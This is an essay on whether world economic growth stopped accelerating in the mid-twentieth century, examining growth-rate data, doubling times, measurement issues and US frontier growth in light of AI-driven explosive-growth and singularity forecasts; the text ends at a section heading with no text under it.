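# Whether World Economic Growth Stopped Accelerating in the Mid-Twentieth Century, and What That Means for Singularity Forecasts

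## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Economists measure the size of the world economy by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of all goods and services produced in a year. GWP has grown for most of the last 12,000 years, and its growth rate has also risen. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates that the world economy began growing by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE. Growth did not pass 0.3% until about 1400, and it passed 3% early in the twentieth century. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

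Davidson's colleague Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The curve follows the estimates closely overall and reaches infinity around 2047. Output cannot become infinite, so the pattern has to break at some point. It may already have done so, since the growth rate has not risen for about sixty years. The curve fits worst in this recent period, which is the one economists know best.

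The acceleration may have ended for good around the middle of the twentieth century, or it may only have paused. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and thinks it is hard to know whether this one is permanent or a pause on the scale of a century. It helps to define a few terms before weighing these readings, because writers use "growth", "constant" and "accelerating" for different quantities, sometimes within one sentence.

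### Output, growth rates and doubling times

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. Output can rise every year for a century while the growth rate falls the whole time.

Growth rates are hard to picture, so it is often easier to think in doubling times, the number of years output takes to double. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time (the 70 comes from the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69). At Davidson's three thresholds, the world economy would have taken roughly 2,300, 230 and 23 years to double. Dividing 70 by the doubling time gives the approximate growth rate. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, and 70 divided by 19 gives about 3.7% a year. The method is less accurate at high rates. For 30% a year it gives 2.3 years, but the exact answer is 2.6.

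GWP figures are in the dollars of a fixed year. To add up countries' output, statisticians convert currencies at purchasing power parity, the exchange rates at which the same goods cost the same everywhere. Roodman's series uses 1990 dollars and starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. That starting value is 4 million people times $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

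Such a measure misses a good deal, because price statistics don't fully capture improvements in goods or the arrival of new ones. The economist Brad De Long, who compiled an earlier million-year series, therefore added an extra quadrupling to growth between 1800 and 2000, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind the essay, leaves that adjustment out because products also got better before 1800 and no one can say by how much. That seems right for a series this long. But if unmeasured gains have come faster since 1950 than in the century before, part of the missing acceleration is a measurement error. De Long's adjustment could not settle this, because it raises the growth rate by the same amount before and after 1950.

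### Population and output per person

GWP equals the number of people times the average output of each. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates very nearly add, which gives an identity that holds in any period and under any theory:

growth of output = growth of population + growth of output per person

Roodman uses it to work out what a sober forecaster might expect by the end of this century. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows to 0.7% a year by 2100. Output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. If the whole world ends up with both of those rates:

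0.7% + 1.7% = 2.4% a year

Roodman rounds this to "2.5%/year or less". (Strictly, one should multiply 1.007 by 1.017, but the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point.)

Output per person, which is the same as average income, is the more familiar measure of what growth does for people. Our World in Data's *Two ways of measuring 160 years of economic growth* reports that the average American was 13 times poorer in 1860 than in 2022. A 13-fold rise is 3.7 doublings, or one about every 44 years, which is a growth rate of 1.6% a year. At 2%, income would have risen nearly 25-fold over the same 162 years. Writers often give the American rate as "about 2%", but the rounding and the choice of starting year both matter more than they might seem to.

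Two economies with the same growth rate can also be in very different condition, because growth can come from more people or from more output per person. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so nearly all growth in GWP came from population growth. Since then rising output per person has contributed a large share, and it will have to contribute most of the growth as birth rates fall.

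### Constant and accelerating growth

Growth is exponential when its percentage rate is constant, which makes the doubling time constant too. It is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. In everyday speech "exponential" means something like "alarmingly fast", but here it describes the less dramatic of the two.

The table compares two imaginary economies that both start with an output of 1. One doubles every 20 years, which is close to the world's recent pace. The other takes 40 years to double the first time, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

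| Output rises | Exponential: years taken | Total years | Accelerating: years taken | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| from 2 to 4 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| from 4 to 8 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| from 8 to 16 | 20 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| from 16 to 32 | 20 | 100 | 2.5 | 77.5 |

The accelerating economy can never get past year 80. Its first doubling takes 40 of the 80 years, the next takes half of the remaining 40, and each later one takes half of the time then left. Some time always remains for another doubling, so output grows beyond any finite number before the end of year 80. Thirty doublings multiply output about a billion times. The exponential economy needs 600 years for them, while the accelerating one completes its thirtieth doubling about two seconds before the end of year 80. This end point is called a singularity date. No real economy could double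 in a matter of seconds, so most authors take such a date as a sign that the formula will fail some time earlier.

The accelerating economy stays smaller than the other until around year 74. But by its fifth doubling it is growing at about 32% a year, above the 30% threshold Davidson uses for explosive growth.

Rising growth rates do not always lead to a singularity date. Suppose successive doublings of output took 40 years, then 20, 13.3, 10 and 8, with the nth doubling taking 40/n years. The growth rate would rise without limit, but so would the total time taken, so output would stay finite at every date. Roodman notes that a 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee can behave this way. Evidence that growth has sped up over history therefore does not show that output was ever heading for infinity. That depends on how quickly the doubling times shrank, which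 has to be estimated by fitting curves to data.

### What might have stopped

Writers on this subject often fail to distinguish three claims: that the growth rate of GWP stopped rising, that it became constant, and that output per person in rich countries has grown at a constant rate. A reader can accept one and reject another.

The weakest claim is that the growth rate of GWP stopped rising. It is true if the rate since some point in the mid-twentieth century has been no higher than before, whether it held steady or fell. Testing it requires a series of world output long enough to cover both the acceleration and what followed. The early figures are poor. Roodman weights the observations by error margins from a historical population database, which run from about ±1% in 2000 to ±25% in 1700, ±75% in the year 1 and ±100% in 10,000 BCE. These errors matter fairly little for deciding whether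 the growth rate has risen since the 1960s, because the recent figures are good.

Maddison's estimates of world output before the industrial era are for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. They are too far apart to show whether the growth rate stayed flat for sixty years in the Middle Ages. We therefore can't tell from them whether the current flat period is the longest there has been.

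The claim that the growth rate became constant is stronger than the claim that it stopped accelerating. If the rate peaked and then drifted down, the first claim would be false but the second could still be true. Ancient data can't test whether the rate became constant. That takes yearly national accounts since about 1950, added up for the world, over a span long enough for wars and recessions to average out. In the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the fund's chief economist, described a "steady growth trajectory" of around 3.3% in recent years, but a few steady years don't show that growth was steady over sixty. Single years don't show much either. The fund's October figures, which appear in Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), were 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, and most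 of the dip in 2026 comes from a war.

The growth identity gives a reason to doubt that a constant world growth rate would arise on its own. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. For GWP to have grown at a steady 3.5%, say, growth in output per person would have had to rise from 1.4% a year to about 2.5%. That is possible, but it would be something of a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out.

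The claim about rich countries concerns output per person at the frontier, meaning the places where it is highest. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier. The evidence comes from the national accounts of one or a few countries over 150 years. The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts growth in American output per person at roughly 2% a year over that period. This is the best documented of the three claims and the one people most often stretch. Some accounts say that the world settled down to a constant 2% around 1960, which applies the American rate per person to GWP. GWP growth also includes population growth and catch-up growth, the faster growth of poorer countries as they adopt technology that the frontier already uses.

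Steady growth at the frontier also began too early to prove a mid-century break. The American growth rate was already steady in the 1870s, while the growth rate of GWP kept rising for most of another hundred years. So the American record cannot by itself show that world growth has stopped accelerating. It is better evidence about the rate towards which the world might drift if population growth and catch-up growth both fade, which is how Roodman uses it in the calculation above.

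This question matters to forecasters because extending the two records gives very different results. At 3% a year, GWP in 2100 would be about nine times what it is now. At 30% a year, it would reach that size in a little over eight years. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a similarly wide range of opinion on what artificial intelligence will do to growth, from the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that it will add less than 2% to US output over ten years to predictions of world growth above 30% a year. Based on the two trends alone, Davidson would give some weight to each, relying more on the steady record for the near future and more on the accelerating one for later in the century.

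## World growth rates before and after 1950

Most figures for world output over the last two centuries go back to Maddison or to the University of Groningen researchers who have continued his database. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found only two long-run growth estimates that came close to best practice, De Long's and the Maddison Project's. The two are not independent, because De Long's *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) multiplied Maddison's figures for output per person since 1820 by the economist Michael Kremer's population estimates.

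### Two centuries of growth rates

The table below uses De Long's figures up to 1990, without his adjustment for new goods, and the World Bank's purchasing-power figures after that. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) also joins its sources at 1990, because the World Bank's series begins then. De Long gives estimates for round years, so the table's periods differ slightly from those in Maddison's *The World Economy*, which break at 1870, 1913, 1950 and 1973.

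| Period | World output (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1850–1875 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1875–1900 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1970–2000 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 2000–2025 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The first row is the least reliable, because De Long inferred output per person in 1800 from the rate of population growth. The later rows agree with Maddison's own summary in the OECD's *The World Economy*, which puts average growth at 1.6% a year between 1820 and 1950 and 3.9% between 1950 and 1998. The joined series also gives 3.9% for 1950 to 2000.

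The growth rate of the world economy more than doubled over the nineteenth century, then stayed about the same for fifty years that included two world wars and the Depression. After 1950 it jumped to nearly 5%, as population and output per person both grew more than twice as fast as before, and it has not been that high since.

Every series of this kind depends on which year's prices it uses to compare countries. Bolt and van Zanden (2024), in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, tested several choices, kept Maddison's 1990 prices for the historical figures, and added 2011 prices for the years after 1990. This gives some support for using De Long's figures, which are also in 1990 dollars.

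Broken down by decade, the postwar record looks like this:

| Period | World output (% a year) | Population (% a year) | Output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1990–2000 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

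The last decade is split at 2019 because output fell by 2.8% in 2020, during the pandemic, and ending a decade that year would make its growth look much weaker than it was.

Small differences in growth between these decades don't mean much, because estimates for the same decade can differ by as much. De Long's figures give 3.3% for the 1990s, half a point more than the World Bank's, partly because he was writing in May 1998 and had to forecast the figure for 2000. Half a point is also about the difference between the 2010s and the years since. Differences between estimates are too small to explain a fall from 5.2% to 3.2%.

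Population growth has slowed in every decade since the 1960s. Growth in output per person also slowed until 2000, so total growth fell. After 2000, growth in output per person rose by about a percentage point, which more than offset the continuing decline in population growth. Total growth has therefore been roughly level over the last half-century, although both of its components changed considerably.

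### Why the IMF and the World Bank publish different rates

The IMF and the World Bank publish different figures for world growth. The IMF's, reported earlier, are 3.5% for 2025, with forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. The World Bank (2026) put growth at 2.9% in 2025 and forecast 2.5% for 2026 and 2.8% for 2027, which is 0.6 points lower in each year. The Bank made its forecasts in June and the IMF in October, but timing explains little of the gap, since the Bank wrote in the autumn, in *The global economy has been resilient* (2026), that forecasts for 2026 were largely intact.

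The two figures differ mainly because the IMF and the World Bank weight countries differently. World growth is an average of national growth rates, weighted by each country's share of world output. The IMF measures these shares at purchasing power parity, while the World Bank's headline figure uses market exchange rates. Haircuts, rents and bus fares cost much less in poor countries than exchange rates would suggest, so converting at market rates understates how much poor economies produce. Poorer countries have also tended to grow faster, so giving them more weight raises the average.

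The size of the effect can be worked out from the IMF's forecast for 2026, as KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) reports it. Advanced economies grow by 2.1%, emerging and developing ones by 3.7%, and the world by 3.1%. For the average to come out at 3.1%, the second group must have a weight of a little over 60%. Suppose its weight were 40%, which is closer to its share at market rates:

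0.6 × 2.1% + 0.4 × 3.7% = 2.7%

The world rate has dropped by 0.4 points even though no country's growth has changed. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also gives its forecast with market-rate weights.

Purchasing power parity is the better choice for judging whether growth stopped accelerating, because the aim is to measure how much the world produces and the historical series also use it. Comparing the World Bank's 2.5% with the 4.9% of 1950–70 would exaggerate the slowdown by about half a point.

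The choice also affects how weak the current decade looks. In its *Global Economic Prospects* of June 2025, the World Bank expected growth to average 2.5% in the 2020s, the slowest of any decade since the 1960s. When the World Bank (2026) published its January forecasts, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that the world was set to grow more slowly than in "the troubled 1990s". At purchasing power parity, the 2020s may be a weak decade but not the weakest. Growth averaged 2.9% a year between 2019 and 2025, against 2.8% in the 1990s, and the average will rise slightly if the IMF's forecasts for 2026 and 2027 are right.

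Purchasing-power weights can also hide a slowdown. Maddison's estimates, which MacroScan's *A Long View of Global GDP Growth* (2008) tabulates, put developing countries' share of world output at 30% in 1950, 36% in 1973 and 49% in 1998. If rich countries always grew at 2% and poor ones at 5%, raising the poor countries' share from 30% to 49% would lift world growth from 2.9% to 3.5%, although neither group had sped up. World growth can therefore stay level while growth in a typical country slows, as long as the faster-growing countries keep gaining share. The World Bank's average growth rate for developing economies has fallen from 5.9% in the 2000s to 5.1% in the 2010s and 3.7% so far in the 2020s.

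### Doubling times

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* presents the growth record as a series of doublings, using De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods. The last row below extends the record with the World Bank's series.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
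| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |
| 2014–15 | 20 |

When doublings are counted from year 0, the shortest is the one that ended in 1975. Since that starting point is arbitrary, it helps to measure from other years too. In De Long's series, output took about 15 years to double from 1950, 1955 or 1960, 17 or 18 years from 1965, and about 20 years from 1970. The fastest doublings therefore began between 1950 and about 1960 and ended between 1965 and 1975.

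Later doublings have stayed close to 20 years. One that started in 1990 took nearly 22 because growth was weak in the 1990s, and one that started in 2000 took 21. Roodman's older series shows the doubling from 2000 finishing by 2019, but in the World Bank's current figures output had risen only 93% by then. The current doubling began around 2015 and was a little under half complete in 2025. At the recent pace, it will end in the second half of the 2030s, after about 22 years.

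Three of the four doublings of world output between 1860 and 1975 took less time than the one before. The exception, which ended in 1940, spanned the First World War and the Depression. The two doublings after 1975 both took longer than the one that ended that year. Christiano described the previous forty years as a period of slowing growth, but still thought "the smart money" was on acceleration resuming eventually. He had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

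### Plateau, peak or rebound

"Stabilised" suggests that the growth rate rose to some level and stayed there. The decade figures fit this fairly well from the 1970s onwards. They range from 2.8% to 3.8% with no clear trend, and the averages for 1970–2000 and 2000–2025 are within 0.2 percentage points of each other. The word doesn't fit the whole period since 1950, because growth was about 1.5 points higher in the first two decades than it has been since.

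That makes a peak followed by a decline look like the better description. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, similarly says that the acceleration weakened over the twentieth century and then reversed in the last fifty years. A reader commenting under Christiano's post goes further, arguing that growth may never return to its highest rates. According to the reader, the world economy has doubled three times since 1965 while growth has fallen from about 6% to about 3.5%, whereas three doublings had almost always raised the rate before.

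The comparison overstates the slowdown because the 6% includes De Long's addition for new goods and the 3.5% doesn't. Without that addition, growth fell from 5.2% in the 1960s to 3.4% since 2000. The fall is still large, and the point about three doublings holds.

But the fall was over by about 1980. At purchasing power parity, growth was faster after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s, so it has not been drifting down ever since the 1960s. The evidence for a continuing decline comes mostly from the last few years, which included a pandemic and a war in the Middle East. The World Bank doesn't consider the decline permanent. Lichtenberg (2026), *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*, a report for Fortune, quotes Gill as expecting that growth in a well-managed 2030s would beat the average of the 2000s. Even that would not return growth to its 1960s rate, since growth in the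 2000s was 3.6%.

A third possibility is that the underlying growth rate was steady and there was never a real peak. Two world wars and the Depression held output down between 1914 and 1945, and the boom afterwards may have been the world economy returning to the path it would otherwise have followed. Growth in the 1960s would then look exceptional only because so much output was lost in the 1930s.

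Extending the earlier trend can test whether growth after 1950 was a rebound. Output grew by 2.0% a year from 1875 to 1900. Had it continued at that rate, output in 1950 would have been only about 2% higher than it was. The world as a whole therefore had very little lost ground to recover, though individual countries such as Germany and Japan had more. By 1970 output was about 70% above the earlier trend, which a rebound can't explain, because a rebound only returns an economy to its trend.

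The boom could have been nothing but recovery if the underlying growth rate in 1900 was already 2.8%, the average for 1900–1970, rather than 2.0%. That would have been a big step up from the preceding quarter-century, but not an impossible one. Even then, growth would have risen from 2.0% before 1900 to 2.8% in 1900–1970 and 3.3% in 1970–2025, which looks more like a slow acceleration that never ended than a steady rate. Some recovery surely happened, and averaging it with the bad years does make the 1960s less remarkable. But such long windows also hide the timing of changes in growth. Nearly all of the rise from 2.8% to 3.3% came from replacing the first half of the century with a more normal period, and there has been essentially no upward trend since 1970.

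The three readings also depend on the starting year. The table compares average growth from various starting years to 2000 with the 3.4% recorded from 2000 to 2025.

| Starting year | Growth from then to 2000 (% a year) | Growth 2000–2025 (% a year) | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 3.9 | 3.4 | falling |
| 1960 | 3.7 | 3.4 | falling |
| 1970 | 3.2 | 3.4 | about level |
| 1980 | 3.0 | 3.4 | rising |

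An analyst could get any of the three trends by choosing the year, so it seems better to examine what happened in each candidate year.

The best candidate for the year the growth rate stopped rising is 1950. In De Long's figures, growth was 5.1% a year in 1950–55, 4.1% in 1955–60, 5.2% in 1960–65 and 5.1% in 1965–70. Since the rate never rose noticeably above its 1950–55 level, the last acceleration happened at the start of the postwar boom or just before. Growth fell to roughly its present level in the early 1970s, where Maddison put his break. It was 3.8% in 1970–75 and has not been above 4% in any decade since.

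Little happened to world output in 1960 itself. The date may be popular partly because the World Bank's yearly figures, which Worldometer's *Global Real GDP* reproduces, begin that year. Because the figures start in the middle of the boom, they show the slowdown of the 1970s but not the rise before 1960.

### Whether better goods hide a continuing acceleration

In a 1997 paper on the history of lighting, the economist William Nordhaus made the best-known argument that price statistics miss improvements in goods. De Long cites the paper as the most eloquent and sophisticated case that standard measures grossly understate growth over the past two centuries. People buy lamps for light. If a new lamp costs twice as much as the old one but gives ten times as much light, the price of light has fallen by four-fifths. A statistician who compares only the prices of the lamps may record an increase.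 Real output is spending divided by prices, so overstating inflation understates growth.

De Long's quadrupling puts a number on the missing part. He remarked that he would be extremely unhappy to receive his current income on condition that he buy only things that people already made before 1800, yet the standard method counts that restriction as no loss at all. In some economic models with a growing range of goods, real output is proportional to purchasing power multiplied by the number of kinds of goods available. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of world spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. If the old kinds account for only a quarter of spending, the range has grown fourfold:

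multiplier = 1 / (1 − share of spending on new kinds of goods) = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

He called this step "somewhat arbitrary", and also published the series without it.

De Long spread the gain evenly over the two centuries, so the adjustment can't account for the slowdown. Growth falls by 1.4 percentage points between 1950–70 and 1970–90 with or without it. The adjustment shortens the fastest doubling to a little under 13 years, but the next one still takes about 17.

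Unmeasured gains could hide a continuing acceleration only if they had grown a lot since the 1960s. Measured growth fell from 5.2% a year in the 1960s to 3.4% after 2000, a drop of 1.8 points. If statisticians missed 0.7 points a year in the 1960s, as De Long's adjustment implies, they would have to have missed 2.5 points a year since 2000 just for true growth to have stayed level. Over 25 years, 2.5 points of missed growth a year would multiply output by about 1.8. By De Long's formula, that would mean about 45% of world spending in 2025 went on kinds of goods and services that did not exist in 2000, compared with about 16% at his usual 0.7 points.

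A share of 45% is hard to believe. Much of what people buy is food, housing, transport and medical care, and most of the kinds of goods and services sold in those categories in 2025 were already on sale in 2000. The share would have to be even higher for growth to have risen since the 1960s.

A smaller error would be enough to change the picture after 1970, where the measured rate is about level. If unmeasured gains rose from 0.7 points a year before 2000 to 1.7 afterwards, growth would have picked up by about a point, making the plateau a modest acceleration. This would require about a third of today's spending to be on kinds of goods that are new since 2000. That share still seems high, but the acceleration is hard to rule out because the formula is based on spending and so misses free services such as online maps, search and video calls, however much people value them. It also leaves out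 improvements to existing kinds of goods, like those in Nordhaus's example.

Measurement errors could also have exaggerated the slowdown. Statistical offices record more of the economy now than they did in 1950, when a larger share of the world's people grew their own food and made their own clothes. As that work moved into shops and factories, some of it was counted for the first time and appeared as growth. If this happened fastest during the postwar boom, true growth in the 1950s and 1960s was lower than recorded, and the later slowdown was smaller.

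## How steady growth in rich countries fits with a changing world rate

World growth jumped to nearly 5% a year after 1950 and fell back after 1970, while output per person in the United States stayed close to a trend of about 2% growth a year. Population growth and catch-up growth account for the difference. The plateau in world growth therefore reflects more than the American trend, and it may be less durable than that trend.

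### The American record since 1870

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) reports that output per person in the United States rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars, which is nearly a 17-fold rise, or 2.0% a year. Growth at a constant rate makes a straight line on a proportional scale, where every doubling takes up the same height. *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (Conversable Economist, 2023) notes that the American economy has sometimes been a little above such a line and sometimes a little below it. The largest departure was the Depression, when output per person fell by nearly 20% in four years, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak.

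Rates for shorter periods vary more. The last row below comes from official data tabulated in *U.S. Economic Growth* (Motahar 2025). The other rows are Jones's figures or are derived from them.

| Period | US output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.8 |
| 1929–1950 | 2.4 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.5 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.8 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.1 |
| 2007–2025 | 1.2 |

The best-known test of this steadiness is a forecast. In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American output per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards, even though school attendance, research and trade all expanded.

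Jones's formal tests are less decisive than the forecast. His best estimate is that the American growth rate rose by 0.013 percentage points a decade, which is practically nothing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to +0.28. That interval includes the world's acceleration of roughly 0.23 points a decade, based on growth in output per person rising from 0.7% a year in 1850–75 to 2.9% in 1950–70. Yearly growth rates vary so much that, on their own, they can't rule out an American acceleration as fast as the world's.

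The level of output is better evidence. If American growth had risen by 0.23 percentage points a decade, output per person in 1987 would have been about twice the forecast. Actual output was slightly below the forecast. This argument assumes that the economy tends to return to its path after a shock. If shocks were permanent, a series of bad ones could have hidden an acceleration. The recovery from the Depression suggests that shocks were mostly temporary.

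The 5% figure holds up less well in later data. Jones's 2015 paper, which uses official figures from 1929 onwards, puts growth at 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Extending the earlier rate to 2007 gives a forecast 30% too low, because a half-point difference in growth, though small on a graph, adds up over 78 years. Jones had already written in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) that a constant trend was only an approximation.

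Some of that half-point may come from differences in the data. Rhode and Sutch explain in *Estimates of National Product Before 1929* that the official American series begins in 1929, so historians had to reconstruct the earlier figures. Comparing growth before and after 1929 therefore means comparing reconstructed figures with official ones. "About 2%" is still a fair description of the period from 1870 to 2007 if it is read as a range of roughly 1.8% to 2.5%.

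### Why the figure is 1.7% since 1820

Roodman's average for the United States since 1820 is 1.7% a year, not 2%. The longer period includes fifty years of slower growth. If output per person rose by 2% a year for the last 150 years and 1.7% for the whole 200, the first fifty must have averaged:

(200 × 1.7% − 150 × 2.0%) / 50 = 0.8%

That is probably too low, because the 2% comes from the newer official figures, which show faster growth than the older ones. With 1.85% for the later period, the same calculation gives 1.25%.

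The United States is also the wrong country to use as the frontier before about 1880. The notes to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024) date its catching up with Britain to around 1880, and attribute part of American growth up to about 1870 to the settlement of new territory. Bolt and van Zanden grade the output estimates for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as only "moderate" in quality for 1820 and 1870, so the exact size of the early shortfall is uncertain.

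Jones combined western Europe and the United States into one series, in which output per person grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. Growth in the richest part of the world accelerated too, but most of that acceleration had happened by the late nineteenth century.

### Europe, Japan and the slowdown since 2007

Few other rich countries have grown as steadily as the United States. In Maddison's figures, output per person grew by about 4% a year in western Europe and about 8% in Japan between 1950 and 1973, compared with 2.5% in the United States. Over a longer period, the European and American growth rates are much closer. The OECD's figures put output per person in 1820 at about $1,200 both in western Europe and in the group made up of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 2001 it was $19,256 in Europe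 and $26,943 in the other four countries, which is average growth of 1.5% and 1.7% a year respectively.

Several economists have tested whether growth in these countries follows a single trend line with temporary disturbances or a trend line that breaks. Ben-David and Papell (1995), in *The great wars, the great crash, and steady state growth*, looked for one break in each of 16 countries. Most had grown steadily for several decades until output dropped suddenly, usually because of a war. Afterwards most grew at roughly double their earlier rate for many decades, even after output had passed its old trend.

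This last finding affects explanations of the postwar boom. Jones suggested in 1995 that the countries with the largest jumps, such as Japan, Germany, Italy and Austria, were rebuilding what the war had destroyed. But the extra growth from rebuilding alone should end when a country regains its old path. Rising above that path makes more sense if these countries were also adopting methods that the United States already used. In that case, they were catching up with American income, and their own prewar trend mattered little.

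Growth also slowed as one would expect from catching up. Between 1950 and 1988, Japan's growth rate fell by an average of 0.18 percentage points a year and Germany's by 0.15. In Britain, Canada and Australia, which had much smaller gaps to close, Jones found almost no trend in growth rates.

In *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001) then allowed two breaks for each country, trying every possible pair of years. Nine of the 16 countries, including the United States, slowed down after a postwar break. Only four breaks fell in 1973–75, so the first oil shock doesn't explain most of the slowdowns. Even so, most countries, including most of those that slowed, were growing faster at the end of the sample in 1989 than before their first break.

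Chen and Zivot re-examined these results with a Bayesian method and found little evidence of the postwar slowdowns, though they agreed that most countries had grown faster after the war. Papell and Prodan's *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth* (2014) used longer records and sorted countries by the kind of break they showed. An unbroken line fitted only the United States and Canada. Seven other rich countries and four Asian ones had lasting changes in their growth rates.

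It is hard to tell whether a change in growth is lasting. Ben-David and colleagues point out that, with limited data, a permanent change looks the same as a very long period of catching up. The steady frontier rate also describes mostly one country, which economists picked as the frontier partly because it ended up the richest. That doesn't make the steady rate an accident, but it is less general than "rich countries grow at 2%" suggests.

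The American rate has been lower since the mid-2000s. Motahar's figures show growth of 2.0% to 2.2% a year in each of the three decades from 1971 to 2000, then 0.8% in 2001–10 and 1.2% in 2011–20. The 2.5% for 2021–25 is measured from the low point of the pandemic, so it isn't good evidence of a recovery. From 2007, the last year before the financial crisis, to 2025, growth averaged 1.2% a year. If it had been 2%, Americans would have been about 15% richer in 2025.

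Slow spells have ended before, as when growth rose from 1.8% between 1973 and 1995 to 2.6% over the next six years. The present spell has already lasted 18 years, though, and its growth rate is lower than in any period in Jones's list, where the lowest rate is 1.7%. The frontier may have departed from its old growth trend, but a few strong years would be enough to cast doubt on that.

### Population, the frontier and catch-up

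American growth was already steady in the 1870s, but world growth kept accelerating for another eighty years. So whatever held American growth steady can't be what stopped the world rate from rising around 1950.

The growth identity makes it possible to see what did change, once growth in output per person is split by comparing it with the frontier:

world growth = population growth + frontier growth + catch-up

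Here frontier growth is the American growth rate per person, and catch-up is the world rate per person minus the American rate. Catch-up is positive when average world income grows faster than American income and negative when it grows more slowly. The table applies this to the world figures given earlier, using Jones's American rates before 1950 and Motahar's after. For 1875–1900, it uses the average American rate for 1870–1929.

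| Period | World output (% a year) | Population | Frontier | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1875–1900 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| 1950–1970 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 1970–2000 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 2000–2025 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The parts don't always add up exactly, but they are close enough to show where the changes came from.

World growth rose by three percentage points after 1950. Faster growth at the frontier contributed about 0.3 points and faster population growth contributed one. About 1.5 points came from catch-up, as the rest of the world stopped falling behind the United States and began to gain on it. Slower catch-up also accounted for most of the fall in world growth after 1970, so American data are little help in dating the peak.

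Between 1970–2000 and 2000–2025, population growth fell by 0.5 percentage points and frontier growth by 0.8 points. Catch-up growth rose by 1.5 points, slightly more than offsetting both declines. If it had stayed at its 1970–2000 level, world growth since 2000 would have been about 1.9%, a steep decline instead of a plateau.

"Catch-up" depends on population shifts as well as on how quickly poor countries grow. People in poor countries have been a rising share of the world's population, which lowers average world income even if no country loses ground. The −0.6 for 1970–2000 therefore doesn't mean that no country was gaining on the United States. South Korea and Taiwan were gaining fast, while the Soviet bloc collapsed and much of Latin America and Africa stagnated.

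The recent figure is also uncertain. Bolt and van Zanden use estimates of Chinese growth since 1950 by the economist Harry Wu, which are generally lower than the official ones. The last row uses a World Bank series based on national statistics. If a country with a sixth of world output overstates its growth by 2 percentage points a year, the estimate of world growth is a third of a point too high, and the whole error falls in the catch-up column. Even after such a correction, catch-up since 2000 would be higher than in 1950–70.

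### Lucas's model of late starters

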